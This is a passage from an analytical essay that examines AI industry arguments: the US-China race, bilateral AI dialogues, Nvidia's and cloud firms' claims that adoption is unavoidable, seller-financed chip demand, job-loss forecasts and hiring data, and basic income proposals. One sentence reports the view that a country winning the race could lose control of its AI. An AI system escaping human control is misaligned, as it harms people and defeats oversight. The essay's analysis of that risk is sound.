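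The size of the American lead matters because a country can delay its AI development by less than its lead and still be ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That estimate predates the models that alarmed the industry in the summer, and opinions since then vary. Alberto thinks China is far behind, while Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The gap is wider in chips, where Bessent puts it at "probably many years".

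Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with worse chips partly because they can learn from the leaders. They read published research, and they can train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. To that extent, an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. People who make the race argument treat China's speed as independent of what the United States does. This is probably false, though nobody knows how much a pause would slow China.

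### Is a lead decisive?

Trump answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Amodei also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger and thinks it would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the Leuven model, these three views correspond to a winner's advantage near its maximum.

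The slogan doesn't define winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first and supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He says China is already ahead in the second, with three billion downloads of the Qwen models in six months. Leavy is right that it would be hard to combine inspections and recalls with models that anyone can download. But competing for downloads is competing for market share, and a country that falls behind this year can recover next year, so this contest is a much weaker reason than a race to superintelligence for refusing ever to slow down.

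In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better model would lead to military victory. Before a country can produce drones, it has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. Even a nuclear monopoly, which the United States held from 1945 to 1949, didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe and blockading Berlin. Superintelligence might be different because it could also speed up the factories and the engineering, which is the best reason to think a lead would be decisive.

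If a lead would be decisive, however, racing is more dangerous. A country that expected to lose everything might attack before its rival finished. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that a country that wins the race could still lose control of the AI it built. They also report less alarming views, such as the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, countries have less reason to fear a first strike and less to gain from racing.

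### Could the two countries check on each other?

Sinha makes a good case that verifying an AI agreement would be hard. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. Sinha writes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

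His comparison also suggests what an agreement could cover. Governments can see large data centres, estimate their power use and track many of the chips, so they could limit computing power even if they couldn't measure how fast a model was improving itself. Such limits would be imperfect, since researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. Inspectors inside the buildings would see more, but both countries would have to let them in.

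So far the two governments have agreed to talk. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue, and the first session took place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would include another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed the arrangement but called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

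The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. This complicates the campaign against state laws, because the RAISE Act requires incident reporting. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 17 November 2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

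Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

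None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent insists that they do not affect the competition. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends expecting no more than regular contact between technical experts. Still, Trump changed his position within two months, which suggests that neither government's refusal may be permanent. He and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

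## Why do chip and cloud companies call AI adoption unavoidable?

Companies that sell chips and computing power make their own race argument to customers. They argue that someone else will use AI, whether a rival firm, another country or a coworker, so the customer should buy it too. This is a claim about what buyers will do, and it could be true even if AI never improved on today's models. For example, a travel agent can lose business to a competitor with a good chatbot.

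The speakers sometimes conflate adoption with AGI. In 2025 Huang was calling data centres "AI factories" because they take in electricity and produce tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that AI models generate. At the White House in September 2026 he said they were becoming "superintelligence factories", echoing Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'*. The new name does not change the hardware that customers buy.

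These speakers also profit directly if the listener agrees. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% in November 2026, so it had about $75 left from every $100 of sales after the direct cost of its products.

### What sellers tell workers and firms

Huang gave the best-known version of his claim at an investment conference in May 2025. According to the transcript, Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), he said it was "unquestionable" that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI", and not to an AI. He advised everybody to take advantage of the technology. Fortune (2025) punctuated the remark differently, so that "unquestionable" applied to the claim that every job will be affected. Punctuation can't be heard in speech, so it isn't clear which claim he meant. He was still using the line in April 2026, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says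 you won't lose your job to AI*.

Huang's line is about how workers rank against each other. Suppose a firm has ten analysts and plans to dismiss two. If two of them refuse to use AI, they will probably be the ones dismissed. If all ten take Huang's advice, the firm still dismisses two, after paying for ten AI subscriptions. The advice can protect any one worker but not all of them, unless AI also leads firms to employ more people. Huang thinks it could, because he believes the world is short of workers and that AI could bring 30 to 40 million back into the workforce. But employers who are short of staff are slow to fire anyone, including people who don't use AI.

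In the same conversation he called AI one of the easiest technologies to use in history, and said that people who don't know how to program it can ask it to teach them. If so, a worker who starts late can catch up quickly and loses little by waiting. A defender could plausibly reply that firms should still hurry because they need time to reorganise work around the tools, even if each person can learn them in a week. That gives their employees little reason to hurry.

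Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, is both an employer and a seller of AI. Del Rey's *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO* (2025) reports that on 17 June 2025 he wrote to hundreds of thousands of employees that those who "embrace this change" would be "well-positioned". ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"* quotes the part where he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years.

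Huang was predicting what other companies would do, whereas Jassy was predicting the size of his own workforce, which he can decide to cut. A more efficient firm can also keep its staff and produce more, so Jassy made a management decision sound like a side effect of the technology when he gave efficiency as the cause.

Amazon published the memo on its corporate blog, where its cloud customers could read that it expected to run its own very large business with fewer people by using the kind of tools it rents out. The memo is good advertising for those tools, and it is better evidence than most advertising because Amazon's own business would suffer if it cut too many jobs.

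Microsoft, which sells AI agents, predicted in its 2025 *Work Trend Index*, an annual report on office work, that every organisation would be on the way to becoming a "Frontier Firm" within two to five years. It used the term for a company organised around AI agents. The prediction is hard to disprove, because a company with one pilot project is arguably on the way.

Sundar Pichai of Google applied the same reasoning to his own company. He told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and Zuckerberg made a similar argument a year later. The cloud companies are also customers, mostly of Nvidia, and they seem to share the fear they encourage in others.

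### What Nvidia tells governments

Nvidia pitches governments on "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own computing infrastructure, data and models instead of relying on foreign companies. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, Huang told government leaders that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on the company's blog. Techzine's *Nvidia CEO* quotes Huang as saying, "You cannot allow other people to do that."

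He advised developing countries to start by building a language model from their own language and cultural data, which he said was "not that costly". On the same day, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced it would build a data centre with Nvidia.

By 2025 Jensen Huang had gone from saying what countries need to predicting what they will do. In Paris that year he said that intelligence infrastructure "will be used by every country, every society", according to Nvidia. Somebody in every country will almost certainly use AI, but it doesn't follow that every country will own the machines, just as every country uses aircraft but very few build them.

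Countries have some good reasons to want sovereign AI. Models trained mostly on English text can serve speakers of small languages badly, and a government might reasonably refuse to let a foreign company hold its hospital records or be able to shut down its tax office's systems. But a country could control its data and have a model that works in its national language by adapting an open-weight model on a modest number of chips, or by sharing a data centre with its neighbours. At the Milken conference, Huang put the price of a one-gigawatt AI factory at $50 billion to $60 billion and said he wouldn't be surprised to see tens of gigawatts built over about ten years. Twenty gigawatts would cost at least $1 trillion, and most of that capacity would have little to do with preserving national cultures.

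Buying chips also creates dependence. The American outlet Axios observed that countries competing for technological independence might end up relying more than ever on one American company, according to *젠슨 황, 유럽 누비며 엔비디아 AI 영토 확장…'소버린 AI' 공략*, Kwon's Korean report on Huang's tour of Europe in October 2026. The US government can also restrict chip exports, so a "sovereign" data centre may still need Washington's permission to get new chips.

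The pitch has worked commercially. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company's sovereign AI business, which sells to governments and national projects, more than tripled to over $30 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to the stock-market site MarketBeat. That was about 14% of Nvidia's total revenue of $215.9 billion for the year (Nvidia, 2026).

On his European tour, Huang announced investments in four French and five British start-ups and urged the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to ease regulation. Kwon writes that government orders could support Nvidia's sales while neoclouds, specialised AI cloud companies that are also Nvidia customers, struggle with falling share and bond prices.

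Nvidia has since changed some of the wording in its post about the Dubai speech. An August 2026 copy is titled "Every Country Needs AI" and replaces "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country". The page doesn't explain the edit. Huang's quotes and the conclusion that countries need to buy are unchanged.

Jensen Huang is still in charge of making Nvidia's case that AI adoption is unavoidable. Nvidia's board reinstated him as CEO on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he resigned over reports of a relationship with a former executive of a company that bought Nvidia's chips. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that a committee of directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

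In December Nvidia extended the ownership argument to businesses. Under the slogan "own your own intelligence", it announced open-weight models that firms can run themselves, though it would prefer they use its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* noted that export controls had recently tightened and that the price of leasing AI chips was falling in some regions.

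### How orders become evidence

A manager who fears falling behind buys AI services. The cloud company sees demand rising and orders chips for current and future customers, and Nvidia reports record sales. Sellers then cite this spending as proof that AI is spreading, which gives the next manager more reason to worry. Each participant treats the others' purchases as evidence that AI is worth having, even though some of those purchases were also guesses. This can happen without anyone lying, and the manager may even be right to buy.

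On Nvidia's February 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress told analysts that forecasts of 2026 capital spending by the five largest cloud companies had risen by nearly $120 billion since the start of the year and were approaching $700 billion. MarketBeat reports that these customers supplied a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Kress was largely citing forecasts of Nvidia's own sales.

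Analysts asked whether customers could keep up their spending. Huang replied that "compute is revenues", meaning that a company without the capacity to generate tokens has nothing to sell (Gerut, 2026). Companies do need capacity to earn this revenue, but adding capacity doesn't bring in customers. Huang did offer evidence of demand, saying that tokens were already profitable for the cloud companies, but an outsider would need the companies' accounts for AI services alone to check this.

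The spending has gone on rising, as the forecasts that Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*, an investor's blog, show.

| Planned capital spending for 2026 | In January 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
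| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft trimmed the $175 billion in capital spending it had planned in July because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so the cut was not a sign of weak demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also reports strong growth in cloud sales at both companies. Cloud sales are better evidence of demand than capital spending because the money comes from customers. But some of the biggest customers are AI labs that pay their bills partly with investors' money, and the investors include the cloud companies. Amazon, for instance, has put billions into Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon.

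The building programme also needs outside money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money, which strong companies often do, but lenders and shareholders can change their minds. Many fund managers evidently don't regard the trend as unstoppable. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

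### When the seller pays for the order

Some of Nvidia's customers buy its chips with money that Nvidia provides or guarantees. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia would have provided up to $10 billion per gigawatt, between a sixth and a fifth of the cost by Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. The letter was not binding, and the following February Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

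In such a deal, the supplier buys shares in the customer, and the customer spends much of the cash on the supplier's chips. The supplier's revenue rises straight away, but the shares will be worth what it paid only if the customer earns enough from the chips, which may take years to find out.

In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial partners began putting together a $500 billion pool to help AI labs, cloud companies and other businesses buy its chips on credit, according to Network World's *Nvidia*. That equals about fourteen months of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate of its latest quarter. Kwon reports that The Information put Nvidia's exposure to neoclouds, through investments and credit guarantees, at more than $170 billion.

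Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and the demand for those cars is still real. Credit lets a customer with a good project start sooner, and Nvidia may judge an AI company's prospects better than a bank would. But orders that the seller financed are not independent proof of demand. In the late 1990s, the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telecoms companies to buy their equipment. The sales looked like evidence of a boom until many of the borrowers failed. The internet kept growing after those failures, so a seller can be right that a technology will spread and still lose a great deal of money by being wrong about when.

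Nvidia also takes on financial risk as a buyer. Its commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The recent increase came mostly from multi-year memory contracts. These commitments suggest that Nvidia believes its forecasts, and they give it a much stronger interest in others believing them.

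### What the adoption figures show

Nvidia's own figures are the sellers' strongest evidence. Revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% on the year before, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of that. Sales to other customers grew much faster, by 195%, which suggests that demand is spreading beyond a few very large companies. But those customers include the neoclouds that Nvidia helps to finance, so the figures don't show how much of this growth came from ordinary businesses.

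A US Census Bureau survey found that 22% of firms had recently used AI as of the end of July 2026. The survey counts all firms equally, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the figure understates how much of the economy's work involves it. Even so, nearly four in five American firms were not using AI, despite claims that no firm could do without it. They may adopt it later, but most have evidently stayed in business so far.

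In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, no higher than a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to want a flat figure. The share doesn't measure the size of the effect, and companies' own estimates are rough, but spending had risen without a matching rise in the share of companies reporting an effect.

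Large buyers still plan to spend on AI. Between May and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, though many expected to wait years for a payoff. Executives would give these answers whether they had good evidence of future profits or feared being the only ones without AI.

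Sellers reply that the gains take time and go to those who start early. Huang can support this with an example from his own industry. At the Milken conference he recalled that Intel, which had far more capital than Nvidia, rejected Nvidia's approach for years because its existing products were so successful. This is a fair warning to companies that make technology, but most firms only use it. A chip maker that misses a new kind of chip may lose the market for good, while an accountant who was late to spreadsheets could still buy the software.

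The best evidence for the reply comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on manufacturers that had adopted AI for uses such as machine vision. Productivity and profitability fell at first, as the firms rearranged production around the new tools. Economists call this a J-curve because performance dips before it rises. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew more strongly over time, so a flat 37% could be the low point before performance improves.

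That finding applies only to firms that survived, and a manager deciding whether to adopt early doesn't know whether the firm will be one of them. If 100 equal-sized firms adopted early, 40 failed and the other 60 each grew by half, the group as a whole would shrink by a tenth. The study does not imply losses on that scale, and it covers older, industrial kinds of AI that may differ from chatbots and agents.

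Electricity is the usual precedent for slow gains from a new technology. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that productivity in American factories rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Many early adopters had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and laid out the building to suit the work, and a firm that built its factory later could do this from the start. The precedent therefore supports patience about AI's results, but it is a poor reason to buy AI this year.

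A firm can also estimate what it would lose by waiting. If a system costs $1 million now and will cost $600,000 next year, buying now makes sense only if a year's head start is worth more than $400,000. It could easily be worth that much to a software company whose competitors have begun releasing products twice as fast, but it might not be to a funeral home for a long time.

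## What do executives say about job losses and basic income?

Jensen Huang tells workers that they can protect their jobs by using AI. Other executives expect so much work to disappear that people will need another source of income. Some of them propose a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) wrote that "this technological revolution is unstoppable", which is less guarded than his language four years later in "The Gentle Singularity". He predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, and that most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies. He proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out the proceeds.

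Altman treats the technology as inevitable and the distribution of its gains as a choice. But a Congress that could take 2.5% of every large company every year, as he proposed, could also tax or license automation. He could reply that voters would prefer a payment to a restriction, and he does predict that politicians who embrace his plan will become "enormously popular". That prediction is about what voters want, and it doesn't show that they can't control the technology.

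### How many jobs, and how soon?

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, argues that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Musk told a Paris technology conference in May 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job".

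Of these forecasts, only Suleyman's has no "could" or "probably". Amodei has become more explicit about his doubts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called lasting job loss "a decent possibility" and wrote that everyone should try to minimise or prevent it. So he isn't claiming that it is inevitable, although he thinks it may turn out to be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

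Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, and automating a task doesn't always remove the job. Suppose AI halves the hours that lawyers need to draft a contract. A law firm with the same orders needs half as many drafters, but if the lower price leads clients to order twice as many contracts, the firm still needs all of them. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where a cheaper process increases the total use of an input. This effect has protected many jobs in the past, though demand for contracts presumably has a limit.

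Comparative advantage is the other standard reason to expect that people will still have work. Suppose an AI system can earn its owner $100 an hour writing software or $20 an hour keeping books. While computing power is scarce, the owner will use the system for software and pay a person to keep the books, even if the AI is better at both. But if another copy can keep the books for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a bookkeeper much more than that. People's wages would then depend on how scarce computing power is, and the cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make it less scarce. Amodei thinks the pace of AI may overwhelm both mechanisms. He could be right, but his forecast depends on this claim, and experience with slower technologies can't settle it.

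Several people who sell AI disagree with Amodei. Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and he expects more productive companies to hire more people. That August Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior staff with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had heard, because a firm that did it would have no experienced staff ten years later. Garman's boss, Andy Jassy, had told Amazon's employees two months earlier to expect a smaller corporate workforce. By June 2026 Altman was saying that the "jobs apocalypse" he had predicted for entry-level work probably wouldn't happen, according to UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication for human resources managers.

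### What has happened to hiring

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their headline figure of 19% compares the two groups. If both started at 100, the exposed group ended at 89, which is 19% less than the other group's 110. The figure is easy to misread as the share of young people's jobs that have gone.

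Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap for young workers has widened from 15% in July 2025, mostly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid.

If Amodei is right, the early stages might well look like this. But an 11% fall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations is still far from the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. His prediction runs until May 2030, so it hasn't been proved wrong.

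It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and warn against reading them as causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. Firms hire juniors partly to train them, and managers find it harder to train and supervise someone they rarely see. The occupations most exposed to AI are also mostly ones that people can do from home, so a study that measures only AI exposure may pick up the effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When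 they examined AI exposure alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about five percentage points by 2025 in occupations with much higher exposure. Remote work alone gave much the same result. When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect held up and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as the explanation, because he dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT. OPB also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that unemployment among younger college graduates rose along with remote work, and that AI didn't explain the rise. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school isn't convinced by the remote work explanation, and told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler's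 measures of remote work were very indirect. He doesn't blame AI either, since employers tell him that it is "mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring". The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that something besides AI has weakened the job market, but AI could still have made it worse for graduates.

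Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work and that it kept widening through mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI. A better test is to look at firms that bought the tools. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses companies' recurring procurement cycles to isolate the effect of adoption. Adopting firms hired fewer early-career software engineers from outside, but their existing staff were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Hiring for other junior technical roles didn't clearly change. The result comes from large firms, and the engineers they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

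AI has probably reduced some large firms' hiring of junior programmers. The evidence for other office jobs is much weaker, and payroll data show no sign of mass displacement. Employers don't seem to expect it soon. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a German-language survey that asked managers how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Among firms that needed entry-level staff, 63% expected no effect, 31% expected to hire fewer and about 6% expected to hire more.

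In an experiment within the survey, some managers imagined needing extra capacity for routine work such as data maintenance, and others for work that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Managers would have to do the replacing on Suleyman's timetable, though they can be as wrong as executives about the future.

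### Who would pay, and how much?

Altman proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US GDP in an earlier blog post, *American Equity*. He gave specific figures in "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of every large company, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal portion.

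He started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15% because the tax would push prices down. With 250 million adults, the sum is

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million ≈ $13,600

a year each, which he gives as about $13,500. The official American poverty line for a person living alone was $12,880 in 2021, so the payment would barely have cleared it even then, and he was describing 2031.

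Half of that payment comes from the assumed doubling. The assumed 15% fall in asset values also looks too small. A plot that earns its owner $5,000 a year might sell for $100,000, a return of 5%. If the owner must pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of the price, a buyer who still wants 5% will offer about $66,700, a third less. If all the taxed assets fell by a third, the payment would be about $10,700.

Altman also suggested delaying the full rate until the economy had grown by 50%, which he says took 13 years the last time. At that pace, nobody would receive the full amount within the decade his figure assumes. He thinks AI will make growth much faster, but he also presents $13,500 as what people would get even if it doesn't. He called the proposal a "conversation starter", but it is more specific than anything the other executives have proposed.

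The land tax deals with a weakness of basic income. Robots might make houses and food much cheaper, but they can't make more land, so landlords could raise rents and collect part of everyone's payment. Musk's version, which he calls "universal high income", doesn't address this problem. He expects machines to produce so much that everyone will be well off, but he has published no comparable account of who would own the machines or pay the income.

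Altman has since moved from taxing wealth to sharing AI itself. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, he suggested a "universal basic compute", under which each person would get a slice of a future model's capacity to use, sell or give away. But he also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, so a person who had to sell their slice to pay rent might get very little for it.

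In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth. The same document recommended retraining and a four-day week without a pay cut, Fortune (2026) reports. AI companies would help to seed the fund by donating shares, and by June industry sources were guessing at donations of between 1% and 5%, according to Fortune (2026). If a company worth $1 trillion gave 5%, the fund would hold $50 billion, and a 4% return would pay $8 a year to each of 250 million adults. Ten such donations would raise that to $80. The shares could rise enormously in value, but the 2021 plan would have taken 2.5% from every large company every year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a rival fund that would be compulsory.

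Amodei would first try to slow job losses. He recommends tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support long-term payments such as a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Either tax would probably fall on Anthropic or its shareholders. He doesn't specify the tax rates or the size of the payments.

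### What $1,000 a month did

The best American evidence on such payments comes from a study that Altman helped to fund. The study came from OpenResearch, a non-profit lab that grew out of a research project he started when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports its results on employment.

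Two non-profits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, including rural counties. Their household incomes were no more than three times the poverty line and averaged about $29,900. Researchers chose 1,000 participants at random to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group. Because the groups were assigned at random, later differences between them are good evidence of what the money did. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, which is very high for a study of this kind.

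People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, though earnings rose in both groups over the period. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

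Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. The study ruled out even small improvements in job quality. Some younger recipients may have pursued more education, but the evidence is only suggestive. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients spent at least $300 a month more and that their net worth hardly changed, because higher debts offset modest gains in savings. OpenResearch, which Altman backed, puts the extra spending at $310 a month, more than half of it on food, housing and transport. Its researchers published these results even though they aren't especially flattering to basic income.

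The study shows what people do with extra money when jobs are available. If AI removed most jobs, the finding that critics of basic income like best, a small drop in hours, would hardly matter. The problem would instead be lost income. The recipients got $12,000 on top of their wages, but someone who lost a $60,000 job and received the same $12,000 would have 80% less income.

The experiment paid 1,000 people for three years, so it can't show what permanent payments to everyone would do to rents or prices. It also didn't require higher taxes. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year, close to the $3.4 trillion that Altman hoped to collect. The experiment doesn't show how people would cope if nobody needed their work, either. Amodei thinks meaning and purpose matter more than money in the end, and he doubts that policy can provide them directly.

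### What the speakers gain

An AI company that forecasts AI will replace workers is also describing what its product can do. An assistant that costs $30 a month brings in $360 a year for each employee who uses it. A system that replaces a junior employee earning $60,000 could sell for $20,000 and still look cheap. Investors who believe AI will take over whole jobs can justify far higher valuations than investors who expect only better office software. Model makers therefore have a reason to talk about replacement, while Huang can sell chips under either forecast.

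The forecasts also hurt the people who make them, because they frighten voters. Amodei thinks that public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for economic anxiety about AI. He says some people in the industry want "better marketing", an idea he rejects. He considers it his "duty as an AI leader" to be open about the risks, and he sees the public's concern as democratic accountability. This is a good reply to anyone who says he should keep quiet. If there is a one in five chance of mass unemployment, governments need to hear about it years ahead, and people inside the labs may see it coming first.

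But a duty to warn doesn't make the warning accurate, and employers who hear it may rush to buy AI. Anthropic would do more good by publishing evidence that others can check, and to some extent it does. Its Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to separate the occupations where AI replaces effort from those where it assists. Their finding about automation therefore depends partly on how Anthropic classifies the use of its own product.

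A promised payment can also make people less likely to oppose AI. In 2021, Altman wrote that everyone who owns a share in Amazon wants the price to rise, and that collective ownership "will align our incentives". He added that a strong government would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against protecting the environment and human rights. A voter whose $13,500 a year depended on the value of AI companies would hesitate to support a law that slowed those companies down. An $8 payment would not have that effect, but a company could still point to it when asked what the public was getting.

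Such promises cost little until they become law. When Anthropic published its framework for job displacement in June 2026, Amodei said the company intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for it and for its proposal on testing models, but he did not name a sum. Altman has already spent money on the OpenResearch study, but that money paid for research on cash payments, not a campaign to introduce them. The super PAC Leading the Future, meanwhile, raised its $125 million to fight state AI laws.

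## Do technology leaders expect humans to merge with AI or be succeeded by it?

Some technology leaders think people can stay relevant only by merging with machines. Others expect AI to succeed humans as the beings that direct the future, and a few of them would welcome it. People often treat the two claims as one because those who favour merging tend to present it as the only way to avoid succession.

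### Merging to keep up

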